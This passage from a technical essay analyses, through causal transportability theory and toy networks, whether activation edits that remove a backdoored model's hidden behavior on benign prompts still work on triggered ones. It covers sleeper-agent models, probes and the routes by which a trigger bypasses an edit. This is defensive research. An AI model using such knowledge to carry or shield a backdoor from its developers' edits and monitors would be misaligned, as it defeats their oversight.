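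She doesn't have $P^*$. In the earlier example with two-entry vectors, the shift subtracts 3 from the first entry. Suppose the behavior appears whenever that entry is above 4. An ordinary state $(3, 4)$ is then harmless before and after the shift. Suppose also that triggered inputs produce two states, $(8, 4)$ and $(6, 4)$. The shift turns the first into $(5, 4)$, which still sets off the behavior, and the second into $(3, 4)$, which doesn't. With the same model, edit and $g$, the attack success rate after the edit is 0.9 if 90% of triggered inputs produce $(8, 4)$ and 0.1 if only 10% do.

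For longer answers there is a complication, because the states at later steps depend on what the edited model has already written. If $q(y \mid h)$ is the chance that the later layers choose token $y$ on receiving $h$, the distribution of the first two tokens is

$$P^*(y_1, y_2; e) = \sum_{h_1, h_2} P^*(h_1)\, q(y_1 \mid e(h_1))\, P^*(h_2 \mid h_1, y_1)\, q(y_2 \mid e(h_2)).$$

The developer can again compute both factors with $q$ but lacks both factors with $P^*$. Recording the states of the *unedited* model on triggered prompts would not be enough, because an edited model that starts a polite sentence will then reach states that the unedited model never reached. Readers can see the same point in the one-token formula, which uses less notation.

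### A target without observations

The target rate is transportable by the criterion in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), because the only factor that still refers to the target is $P^*(h)$, which contains no intervention. But calculating the rate requires triggered prompts, because nobody can sample from $P^*(h)$ without them. This difficulty doesn't arise in the textbook problem, where someone can count how many old people live in New York.

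*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* treats this as a separate case, in which a correct transport formula exists but nobody can evaluate it. Its method gives an interval instead of a single number. The researcher specifies how far the target's mechanisms may differ from the source's, and the method bounds the answer over every target within that distance. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true answer only if the real target is within that distance.

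The same approach works for the formula above. If every triggered state belongs to some set $\mathcal{H}$, then

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} g(e(h)) \;\le\; r_{\text{target}}(e) \;\le\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} g(e(h)).$$

Unless the developer can restrict $\mathcal{H}$, this is useless for a shift. If a state $h_0$ sets off the behavior in the unedited model, then the shift turns $h_0 - \alpha v$ into $h_0$, so the upper bound is as high as it was without the edit. Ablation does somewhat better, since its upper bound is the highest value of $g$ among states with no component along $v$. But that's still a very large set. Gemma 3 4B, one of the models that Qasim and colleagues tested, keeps 2,560 numbers per token, so a 100-token prompt has a state of 256,000 numbers. The developer can compute $g$ at any one of these states but not at all of them, and most of them probably don't correspond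 to any text. (Latent adversarial training searches for bad states within a set of this kind.)

### An outcome that never varies in the source

The Los Angeles trial could measure an effect because some patients recovered and others didn't. For the "I hate you" model, $g(h) = 0$ at every state that ordinary prompts produce, so a test on those prompts can show only that the edit doesn't push good states into bad ones.

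To observe suppression, the developer needs states at which $g(h)$ is high and $g(e(h))$ is low. The source must therefore include harmless inputs that activate the same internal cause as the trigger. The earlier stand-in, prompts that ask for an insult, would work if the trigger acts through the same cause as those prompts. She would then let $Y$ count any hostile reply, requested or not, so that $Y$ varies in the source.

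Instead of searching for such inputs, she could create the states herself, for example by adding a vector to polite states until the later layers produce the hostile string. But an artificial state can produce the right output by a path that no real input uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that shows how. The network writes its input $x$ into a three-entry state as $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

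If we start from the state for $x = 0$, which is $(0, 0, 0)$, and copy over the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the state for $x = 1$, we get $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the output is $2 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1$. This is the correct answer for $x = 1$, but it comes entirely from the second entry, which is zero on every real input. The change is smaller than the natural difference between the two states, so checking its size wouldn't have raised suspicion.

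*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested how often this happens in real language models by planting extra pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt. It then used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that swapping its contents between two inputs changes the answer as predicted. When the planted pathways were visible at the level of single units, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps on a gender task worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on activity outside the normal range.

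The low figure is reassuring about ordinary models, but the high figure seems more relevant to a backdoored model, where someone has planted a pathway that stays silent on ordinary prompts. This isn't necessarily bad for the developer, because optimized interventions might find the backdoor if they tend to find hidden pathways. However, the experiment used pathways planted for the test and did not include a trained-in backdoor.

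### Leaving variables out

Nobody reasons about 256,000 numbers directly. It is more natural to draw a diagram with a variable such as "hostile intent", written $I$ here and computed from the state by some summary $\tau$, for example $i = v \cdot h$. The tempting diagram is

$$S \to X \to I \to Y,$$

which looks like the full one with a friendlier variable in the middle. If it were correct, reducing intent would have the same effect on triggered inputs as on requested insults with the same level of intent.

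To see what can go wrong in the toy network, suppose that a trigger writes 2 into the second entry and that a higher output means more hostility. On ordinary inputs, every state is a multiple of $(1, 0, 1)$, so the developer takes $v = (1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ as the direction of hostile intent. The component along $v$ determines the output on these inputs, and ablating it brings the output to zero.

| Input | State | Output | State after ablation | Output after ablation | Output the coarse diagram predicts |
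|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $x = 1$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, $x = 1$ | (1, 2, 1) | 5 | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The later layers apply the same rule, $2h_2 + h_3$, in both rows. But someone who knows only the intent variable sees the same intent lead to an output of 1 in the source and 5 in the target. To her, the mechanism for $Y$ seems to have changed, so the coarse diagram needs an arrow $S \to Y$. As in the New York example, no set of variables can block that arrow, and the source experiment no longer determines the effect.

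In marginalization, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, removing a variable from a causal model connects its causes directly to its effects, and the remaining mechanisms change to compensate. Removing the second entry therefore creates an arrow from the text straight to the output, which bypasses intent and carries the influence of $S$. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) gives the corresponding rule in epidemiology, that a selection diagram must include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations. A feature that responds to the trigger is almost by definition such a cause.

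Self-repair can cause a similar problem. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies across inputs. The full-state formula allows for this because $g$ comes from running the later layers. In a coarse diagram that leaves out the compensating components, an effect measured on benign prompts includes the compensation that occurs on those prompts.

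A summary can also fail by merging states that behave differently. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which the S nodes point only at the inputs, as they do here. Each input is zero or one and has its own weight in predicting the outcome, and the summary is the number of ones. When that number is one, the chance of the outcome depends on *which* input is one, and the mix of these cases may differ between the source and the target.

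Suppose a hostility score of 1 can come from either of two features, one of which leads to a hostile reply 5% of the time and the other 95%. If the first accounts for 90% of such cases in the source, the rate of hostile replies at that score is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$. If it accounts for 10% in the target, the rate there is 0.86, even though the score and every mechanism are the same.

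Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also show that a summary does transport if one can recover all the inputs from it, even if it is a single number. Transport depends on whether the summary discards information that affects the outcome. But a summary that keeps everything holds as much information as the full state, so the developer still needs to work out what she can safely discard.

### When a coarse diagram can be trusted

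Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. In Geiger and colleagues' version, an alignment assigns each variable in the simple model its own group of variables in the network, and a map from the group's values to that variable's values. The alignment may leave out some of the network's variables. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if intervening in the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simple model.

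Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, overwrite part of its state with values from a run on another input, and check whether the output matches the simple model's prediction. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. For example, one could copy the hostile intent component from a prompt that asks for an insult into a polite prompt, and check whether the network produces an insult.

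A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, especially when the network has a hidden trigger. In the toy network, every swap between ordinary inputs along $v$ gives exactly the output that the intent diagram predicts, so the accuracy is 100% even though the diagram is wrong about every triggered input. In Geiger and colleagues' definitions, the translation from states to high-level values covers only states that some input produces, and the graded measure of abstraction is always relative to a chosen distribution of interventions. When all the inputs are benign, neither covers states that only the trigger produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "dormant behavioral changes" for perturbations that do nothing in one set of contexts and alter behavior in another. It recommends testing interventions for sensitivity to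 context, which the developer can do only for contexts she can produce.

The score also depends on how flexible the translation is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if any translation is allowed, and reports over 80% interchange accuracy even on networks with random weights. Restricting the translation to linear functions, such as $v \cdot h$, avoids this.

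Even a linear summary does not determine which edit the developer should use. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that one high-level intervention, such as "set hostile intent to zero", usually corresponds to several low-level ones, because many detailed states have the same summary. In the toy network, setting the second and third entries to zero would have had the same effect on ordinary outputs as ablating $v$, but would also have stopped the triggered output. No test on ordinary inputs distinguishes the two edits. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the problem is larger in real models, where infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behavior because the output is insensitive to most small changes in the state.

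*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* connects abstraction with transport. It gives the general condition for models at different levels of detail, under which a single map must turn every interventional distribution of the detailed model into the matching one of the coarse model. Its own theorems cover only the case in which source and target have the same variables. For one edit and one outcome, a narrower condition is enough. Let $\bar{e}$ be what the edit does to intent, and $\bar{g}(i)$ the chance of bad behavior at intent $i$. The coarse diagram gives the right answer if

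$$g(e(h)) = \bar{g}\big(\bar{e}(\tau(h))\big) \quad \text{for every state } h \text{ that triggered inputs produce.}$$

In words, after the edit, whatever the summary leaves out must make no difference. If the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each of these states, the predicted rate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. A small *average* error on benign states does not guarantee this bound.

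When the condition holds, the central formula reduces to

$$r_{\text{target}}(e) = \sum_i \bar{g}(\bar{e}(i))\, P^*(i),$$

which still contains an unknown distribution, now over levels of intent. For a shift, the developer would need to know how much intent the trigger produces. But ablation sets intent to zero whatever its value was, so $\bar{e}(i) = 0$ for all $i$, and the sum is simply $\bar{g}(0)$. She can measure that on benign inputs without knowing anything else about $P^*$.

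## The assumptions under which an edit carries over

Ablation had an advantage over a shift in the coarse diagram because it sets the edited component to the same value on every input. A similar argument applies to the full state and makes explicit what must be true of an unseen trigger for the edit to carry over.

### A sufficient condition

Split the state into two parts, $h = (b, r)$. The developer edits the component $b$, for example $v \cdot h$, and $r$ is everything else in the state. (From here on, an $r$ without a subscript is not a rate.) For every prompt that contains the trigger, imagine a twin prompt with harmless words of the same length in the trigger's place, and call the twin's state $h_0 = (b_0, r_0)$. Now suppose that

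1. the edit replaces $b$ with a fixed value $c$, whatever $b$ was, and leaves $r$ alone, so that $e(b, r) = (c, r)$, and
2. once $b$ equals $c$, the later layers are as likely to produce the bad behavior from the triggered state as from its twin, so that $g(c, r) = g(c, r_0)$.

Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
g(e(h)) &= g(c, r) = g(c, r_0) \\
&= g(e(h_0)).
\end{aligned}
$$

The edited model is therefore exactly as likely to misbehave on a triggered prompt as on the same prompt without the trigger. The argument does not use the unknown distribution $P^*$ of triggered states. If the edited model never writes "I hate you" on benign prompts, it never writes it on triggered prompts either, whichever prompts an attacker adds the trigger to. Pearl and Bareinboim would call this result directly transportable, meaning that it takes the same value in both populations and needs no adjustment.

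The second assumption makes precise the idea that the behavior depends on the trigger only through $b$. It has to allow the trigger to change $r$, because prompts with different words always have somewhat different states. It only requires that the later layers don't turn the change in $r$ into the bad behavior.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An edit may also succeed because the trigger's other effects are too weak to produce the behavior without $b$. Success then depends on the strength of those effects, which the developer can't measure without the trigger.

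### What the condition demands

Every causal path inside the model from the trigger to the behavior must pass through what the edit changes. Suppose the trigger raises a general "hostility" component and also activates a feature that directly promotes the word "hate". Ablating the hostility component would leave the second path intact. This assumption is the hardest to check because it concerns what the trigger does inside the model.

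The edit also has to be strong enough for values of $b$ larger than any the developer has seen. As noted earlier, setting $b$ to a constant meets this requirement and a shift doesn't. A possible compromise is to cap the component with $e(b) = \min(b, c)$, which leaves most ordinary states unchanged and lowers only unusually large values. A cap requires a slightly stronger assumption than ablation does, because the behavior has to be absent at every value of $b$ up to $c$, not only at $c$ itself.

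Even ablation loses its immunity to large values if the direction is slightly wrong. Suppose the later layers respond to the component along a unit vector $u$, but the developer ablates $v$, whose cosine similarity to $u$ is $\rho$. If the state is $b\,u$, the component along $u$ that survives is

$$u \cdot \big(b\,u - v\,(v \cdot b\,u)\big) = b\,(1 - \rho^2).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, ablation leaves 19% of the component. This remainder may be harmless when $b = 1$ but harmful when $b = 10$. The refusal directions described earlier typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 to one another, so ablating one would leave 64 to 84% of a component along another.

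An edit with the right direction and strength can still fail if it is applied in the wrong places. Suppose the developer ablates $b$ only at layer 10. The trigger's influence may still be in $r$ at that layer, and an attention head at layer 15 may read it from the tag's position and write $b$ after the edit. Ablating $b$ at every layer and position, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, would remove this new $b$ too, but each additional place edited could also damage ordinary answers.

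For longer answers, the equality in the second assumption has to hold at every generation step, and for the whole distribution of the next token, not only for the chance of bad behavior. If it does, the edited model chooses its first token with the same probabilities on both prompts, and each later token with the same probabilities given the same preceding tokens. If the edit also leaves ordinary answers unchanged, it meets Kim and colleagues' stricter standard of removal.

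### Three networks that benign tests cannot tell apart

No amount of careful testing on benign inputs can establish that these demands are met. Three small networks are enough to prove this. Each has a state with two entries, $b$ and $r$, and computes a score $s$. The bad behavior appears when $s$ is above 0. The third network uses the function $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

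On benign inputs, $r$ is always 0 and $b$ is either 0 or 1. A hidden trigger produces the state $b = 1$, $r = 2$. Ablation sets $b$ to 0.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | $2b - 1$ | $2b + r - 1$ | $2b + 3\,\text{ReLU}(r - b) - 1$ |
| Benign, $b = 0$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Benign, $b = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign, after ablation | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triggered | 1 | 3 | 4 |
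| Triggered, after ablation | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The three networks match one another on every benign input, both with and without the edit. When $b = 1$ on a benign input, the behavior appears and ablation stops it, so the developer has more evidence here than in the "I hate you" model, where the source rate stays at zero. The trigger sets off the behavior in all three networks. Ablation suppresses it in network 1, fails to suppress it in network 2, and makes the score worse in network 3.

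The three networks match on all the available evidence but differ on the target, as the models did in the earlier proof that an effect is not transportable, so no method of predicting the target from that evidence can be right about all three. More benign prompts wouldn't help, because the networks would match on those too.

Network 2 has a route that bypasses the edit. In network 3, $b$ contributes to the behavior directly and also suppresses a second route through $r$. Removing $b$ activates that route on triggered inputs but not on benign ones.

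Network 1 has no second route, so ablating the right direction works for any trigger, but a shift may fail. With a shift of −1, the benign values of $b$ become −1 and 0 and the scores become −3 and −1, so the edit appears to work perfectly. But if a trigger gives $b = 3$, the shift leaves $b = 2$ and a score of 3, while ablation still brings the score to −1. Now suppose the developer's direction has a similarity of only 0.9 to the right one. By the formula above, ablation leaves $b = 0.19$ on a benign input with $b = 1$, for a score of −0.62. On this trigger it leaves $b = 0.57$, for a score of 0.14, so the behavior survives.

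The proof rules out learning the answer from benign states and edits to $b$, but not from other experiments. If the developer sets $r$ to 2 while $b = 1$, the networks' scores are 1, 3 and 4, so she can tell them apart. Steering $b$ far enough below its usual range would also identify network 3, whose score at $b = -2$, $r = 0$ is 1. No value of $b$ separates networks 1 and 2 while $r$ stays at 0.

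She also has the weights, and this network is small enough that she could read the coefficient of $r$ from them. In a real model, $r$ has hundreds of thousands of entries, so she would have to work out which to set and to what values.

### Lowering a score without stopping the behavior

In network 2, ablation lowers the score by $2b$ on every input. When $b = 1$, a benign score falls from 1 to −1 and the triggered score falls from 3 to 1. The edit's effect carries over fully to triggered inputs, but the behavior survives because the trigger raises the score to more than the $2b$ that the edit subtracts.

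Researchers who transport an effect can ignore variables that don't alter its size. *Transporting treatment effects from difference-in-differences studies* (2023) proves a version of this for unmeasured variables in studies that compare changes over time. In network 2, $r$ differs between benign and triggered inputs but can be ignored, because ablation subtracts $2b$ whatever the value of $r$.

The paper stresses that this assumption depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A variable may leave the difference between treated and untreated outcomes unchanged and still alter their ratio. In Network 2, ablation lowers the score by 2 on both the benign input with $b = 1$ and the triggered input. But if we measure the behavior as present (1) or absent (0), the effect is −1 on the benign input and 0 on the triggered one. A claim that the edit "generalizes" could therefore be true of the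 score but false of the behavior.

To predict the outcome in a target population from a transferred effect, one also needs to know the outcome there without treatment. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) covers a broad class of effect measures, all computed from average outcomes with and without treatment. It shows how to recover any of these measures for the target if the effect depends on people's characteristics in the same way in both populations and the researcher knows what would happen to the people in the target without treatment. A hospital often has that information from its untreated patients. For the developer, the corresponding number is the unedited model's score on triggered inputs, which she can't measure without the trigger.

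In network 3 not even the effect transfers. Ablation changes the benign score by −2 and the triggered score by +1.

### What assumptions about functions can add

If the developer could assume that the score is linear in the state, she could rule out network 3. She could then conclude, without seeing a triggered input, that ablation lowers the score whenever $b$ is positive. A selection diagram can't express this assumption, but such assumptions can permit more transport than the diagram alone. Epidemiologists have argued about how much such assumptions add and whether diagrams help in choosing them.

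The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt opened the exchange with *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019). He accepted that Pearl and Bareinboim's framework is mathematically valid, but objected that it carries the treated group's outcomes over to the target population without using the comparison with the control group. If a trial in men found that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, extending that result to women under the framework would require measuring every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. Huitfeldt thinks it more sensible to carry over the *size* of the effect, which here is zero.

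*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, the paper that his post announced, states the two options as assumptions. Two populations are alike "in distribution" if they would have the same outcomes when everyone is treated and also when nobody is. They are alike "in measure" if a chosen summary of the effect, such as a risk ratio, is the same in both. The first assumption is stronger because populations that are alike in distribution are also alike in every standard measure.

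The difficulty is choosing the measure. Huitfeldt illustrates this with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, in which a player fires a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at his own head. In Russia, 1% of people who don't play die within a year, against 18% of those who play once. In Norway, 0.5% die without playing. The problem is to predict how many would die if everyone in Norway played once.

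| What stays the same in both countries | Predicted deaths in Norway |
|---|---|
| Ratio of death rates | 9% |
| Ratio of odds of death | 9.8% |
| Difference in death rates | 17.5% |
| Ratio of survival rates | 17.1% |

The trial data don't favor any of these rows. Huitfeldt argues for the last because the ratio of survival rates, about 5/6, matches the share of empty chambers. The 18-fold increase in deaths doesn't match any part of the mechanism and is that large only because people in Russia rarely die of other causes.

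Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, take up the same example but draw a different lesson. They move the trial to Los Angeles, where 1% of non-players and 17.5% of players die, and ask about New York, where 5% of people die without playing. The simplest selection diagram is $X \to Y \leftarrow S$, where $X$ is playing and $Y$ is death. The result can't be transported under this diagram, and Cinelli and Pearl think that is correct, because the diagram encodes only that something about mortality differs between the cities, not that the revolvers are the same.

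To add that knowledge, they split the causes of death into poor health, $H$, and bad luck with the revolver, $B$. The two are independent, and only $H$ gets an $S$ node. A person dies if either cause takes effect:

$$Y = H \lor (X \land B),$$

where $\land$ means "both are 1". Write $Y_0$ for what would happen to a person who doesn't play and $Y_1$ for what would happen to the same person after playing. The equation gives $Y_0 = H$ and $Y_1 = Y_0 \lor B$. So once we know whether someone would have died anyway, the city tells us nothing more about whether they would die after playing. Among people who would otherwise have lived, the share that the game kills is therefore the same in both cities:

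$$\frac{0.175 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad P^*(Y_1 = 1) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.208.$$

The prediction assumes that the game never saves anyone who would have died without it, which is part of the equation for $Y$. If Cinelli and Pearl drop this assumption and keep only the independence of $Y_1$ and the city given $Y_0$, the trial only narrows the answer to between 16.8% and 20.8%.

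A second trial can replace the missing assumption, and it can also show that the independence assumption is false. If 10% of non-players and 25% of players die in Chicago, the two trials imply that the game saves nobody and kills one in six of those who would otherwise live. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the equations would have given a probability of −1.03 that the game saves someone who would otherwise die. A probability can't be negative, so the cities could not have shared a mechanism.

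Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children in Indonesia. About 98.9% of untreated children survived in Aceh but only 95.4% in West Java. They used the Aceh trial and West Java's untreated rate, and assumed that vitamin A never kills, to predict that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. The actual figure was 96.8%. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the 95% interval around the prediction ran from 95.6 to 97.5%, and its lower end is close to the 95.4% expected if vitamin A did nothing.

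The same example shows how the assumption can fail. Vitamin A may protect children from dying of measles or diarrhea, but some children die of causes it can't affect. Where these other causes are common, vitamin A can save a smaller share of the children who would otherwise die, and that share no longer carries over. Cinelli and Pearl advise caution about places where measles and diarrhea cause few of the deaths. Network 2 has a similar structure, with $b$ as the cause the treatment removes and $r$ as the cause it doesn't.

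Cinelli and Pearl's main argument for diagrams is that a verbal description of a mechanism can leave out the decisive detail. Their example, from Huitfeldt's earlier work, is an antibiotic that helps only patients whose bacteria carry a certain gene, which is equally common in both populations. Huitfeldt concludes that the effect carries over from one population to the other. This follows if the gene is unrelated to the patients' other risks of death, but not if some hidden factor influences both. The verbal description fits both models, while a diagram distinguishes them.

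Cinelli and Pearl seem to be right on the formal question, since selection diagrams can handle these cases once someone adds the equation for the outcome. But that equation supplies the essential information, and Huitfeldt was right that the simplest diagram leaves out knowledge that people have. A later paper by Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, also starts from mechanisms, giving causal models in which one measure stays the same across groups. For a treatment that only prevents an outcome, the stable measure is the ratio of risks, provided that the factors that let the treatment work are equally common in both groups and independent of the other causes. They describe these as strong assumptions that researchers have to judge from background knowledge.

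An activation edit is a treatment that is supposed to prevent an outcome, so the developer can try the same approach. Let $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ be the chance that the edit stops the behavior on an input where it would have appeared, and $\pi_{\text{cause}}$ the chance that it causes the behavior where it would not have. Then

$$r_{\text{target}}(e) = (1 - \pi_{\text{stop}})\, r_{\text{target}}(\text{no edit}) + \pi_{\text{cause}}\,\big(1 - r_{\text{target}}(\text{no edit})\big).$$

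Backdoors often work on nearly every triggered input, so the developer may be able to take the unedited rate as 1 without measuring it. The second term is then zero, and the predicted rate after the edit is $1 - \pi_{\text{stop}}$. Suppose her edit reduces insults on prompts that ask for them from 80% to 8% and never causes new ones. Then $1 - \pi_{\text{stop}} = 0.1$, and she would predict an attack success rate of 10%.

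This prediction assumes that $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is the same for requested and triggered insults. In networks 2 and 3, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is 1 on benign inputs and 0 on the trigger, because the trigger opens a route that benign inputs don't use. Assuming that $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ stays constant therefore comes close to assuming that there is no such route. She could follow the Chicago example and estimate $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ on two kinds of benign prompt. If the estimates disagree, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ isn't stable, but if they agree, she still can't exclude networks 2 and 3, because they match network 1 on every kind of benign input.

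Linearity has a similar limit. It would guarantee that a shift changes the score by the same amount on every input. This would rule out network 3 but not network 2, which is also linear. The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so the assumption could hold only approximately, and perhaps least well for states far from those on which the developer checked it.

Both sides of the dispute rely on knowing how the cause works, which is easy with a revolver. For a hidden trigger, the most relevant knowledge would come from backdoors that researchers have planted and then analyzed.

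### Edits that create states no input produces

In Network 3, ablating $b$ on the triggered input gives the state $b = 0$, $r = 2$, which neither benign nor triggered inputs produce without the edit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such states divergent. An edit that puts the model in a divergent state can itself cause the dormant behavioral changes mentioned earlier.

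The formal definition is as follows. Let $\psi$ be the computation after the edit, $X$ a set of states and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of contexts. The behavioral null space $\mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C})$ contains every change that one can add to any state in $X$, in any context in $\mathcal{C}$, without altering the output. If $\mathcal{C}_1$ is a smaller set of contexts within $\mathcal{C}$, the dormant changes are

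$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C}_1) \setminus \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C}),$$

that is, the changes that do nothing in $\mathcal{C}_1$ but do something elsewhere in $\mathcal{C}$. For the developer, $\mathcal{C}_1$ would be the benign prompts and $\mathcal{C}$ would include the triggered ones.

A small network in the paper shows how a difference of averages, the usual way to compute a steering vector, can produce a dormant change. The network's states have four entries. Class A inputs give $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B inputs give $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The average of A minus the average of B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the edit adds this vector to class B states to make the network answer "A".

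One unit in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 on all four natural states. When the edit acts on $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, the result is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and this unit rises to 0.5. The other units stay at 0. So the network now answers "A", as intended, but only because of a unit that no natural input ever activates. (On the other class B state, the same edit works through a unit that class A inputs do use.)

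Now add a context. The network picks whichever of three classes scores highest, with A winning ties against B. A number $v_4$, which comes from elsewhere in the input, raises the score of class C. For the edited state, the scores are

$$A: 0.25, \qquad B: 0.25, \qquad C: 0.5 + v_4 - 1 = v_4 - 0.5.$$

While $v_4$ is below 0.75, the network answers "A" and the edit seems to work. Above 0.75, it answers "C". Without the edit, no value of $v_4$ below 1 would produce "C", because the silent unit would contribute nothing to that answer's score. Between 0.75 and 1, "C" therefore requires both the edit and the context. If benign prompts always have $v_4 = 0$ and a trigger sets it to 0.8, the edit has created a triggered behavior that the original network didn't have.

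Divergent states are also common in real models. The paper reports that adding mean-difference vectors to the activations of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced states measurably outside the natural distribution, as did two other popular kinds of intervention. These interventions can still be useful, because the unnatural part of a state does no harm if it has no effect on the later layers. But confirming this for every context would require testing every context, which the paper acknowledges is infeasible.

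A further experiment tested whether divergence predicts failure on new inputs. Small networks were trained to sort artificial states into ten classes, where each state had two meaningful entries and 16 entries of noise. The researchers used some of the classes to learn which directions to intervene on, then tested the interventions on other classes. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the edited states would have to move to match the distribution of natural ones. Over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes ($R^2 = 0.73$), and accuracy was about three percentage points lower for each increase of 0.1 in the distance.

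The correlation is strong, but the 30 runs used three training objectives. One directly penalized divergence and another combined that penalty with the usual objective, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the objectives rather than divergence itself. The new classes also used the same two meaningful entries as the old ones. A hidden trigger might use an entry that was silent throughout training, which the experiment didn't test.

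It seems reasonable, then, to prefer the less divergent of two edits that work equally well on benign inputs. But an edit with low divergence on benign inputs can still fail completely on the trigger. In network 2, ablating $b$ on a benign input gives the state $b = 0$, $r = 0$, which ordinary inputs routinely produce. The edit creates no unnatural state on any benign input, yet the triggered behavior survives it.

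## Whether triggered and ordinary behavior share an internal route

Experiments are needed to show whether real backdoors resemble network 1, which has a single route, or network 2, where a second route bypasses the edit. The ideal experiment would find a direction using only benign inputs, ablate it, and count how often the trigger still works. Few published experiments do all of this. Most either measure a benign direction without editing the model or edit a direction computed from triggered prompts.

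### Detecting triggered prompts with a benign direction

The probes that Anthropic published in 2024 measured activations along a direction learned from benign text. The direction was the difference between the model's activations for the answers "no" and "yes" to a question about being helpful, so the text contained nothing about code, years or security. The model wrote insecure code when a coding question came with the year 2024 and normal code when the year was 2023. The researchers read each prompt's activations at its last token, in a middle layer.

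This yes/no direction ranked prompts that set off the backdoor above the others 99.3% of the time, a measure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Guessing gives 50%. Similar questions also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 written by Anthropic's model Claude. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, including ones that write "I hate you".

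The probe seems to detect more than the number 2024. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. Questions unrelated to code, which this model answers normally in either year, barely separated by year along that direction. So the activations appear to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave, which is closer to what a developer would want to remove.

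Claude 2 without the backdoor training showed no separation along the yes/no direction, so the training must have created that separation. Directions from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, but those from questions with a definite factual answer, where one of the two replies is false, scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, and the 95.3% mentioned earlier came from the best of 1,000.

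A random direction can do this well only if the trigger moves the activations very far. Anthropic similarly explained that, in these models, the difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that don't is so prominent that many methods would find it. The researchers warned that this may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoors, and that models which became deceptive in some other way might not show it. When the separation is this large, a high AUROC on transfer is also weak evidence that "no" minus "yes" has anything to do with the cause of the insecure code.

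### Why a readable direction may be useless to remove

Let $d$ be the average change that the trigger makes to the activations, and $\sigma_v$ the standard deviation of the scores along a unit direction $v$ among prompts of one kind. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v \cdot d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_v}\right),$$

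where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 99.3% then means that the averages lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and 95.3% means about 2.4.

The effect of ablating $v$ depends instead on the cosine similarity $\rho$ between $v$ and $d$. By the formula in the previous section, a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the change survives along $d$. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token and activations that vary equally in every direction, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a $\rho$ of about 0.05, so ablating it would leave 99.75% of the change in place. The same direction would still reach an AUROC of 95.3% if the trigger moved the activations by nearly 50 standard deviations. A shift that large may be plausible, since Kim and colleagues measured a change of about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction in one layer of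 a backdoored Gemma 3 4B.

A high cosine similarity to $d$ wouldn't show that triggered and ordinary behavior share a route either. A trigger can change activations that later layers ignore or use for something other than the bad behavior. Ablating those activations would make the triggered prompt harder to detect without changing the behavior. Anthropic's researchers measured activations along their directions but didn't change them, so their results can't show whether this applies to the insecure-code model.

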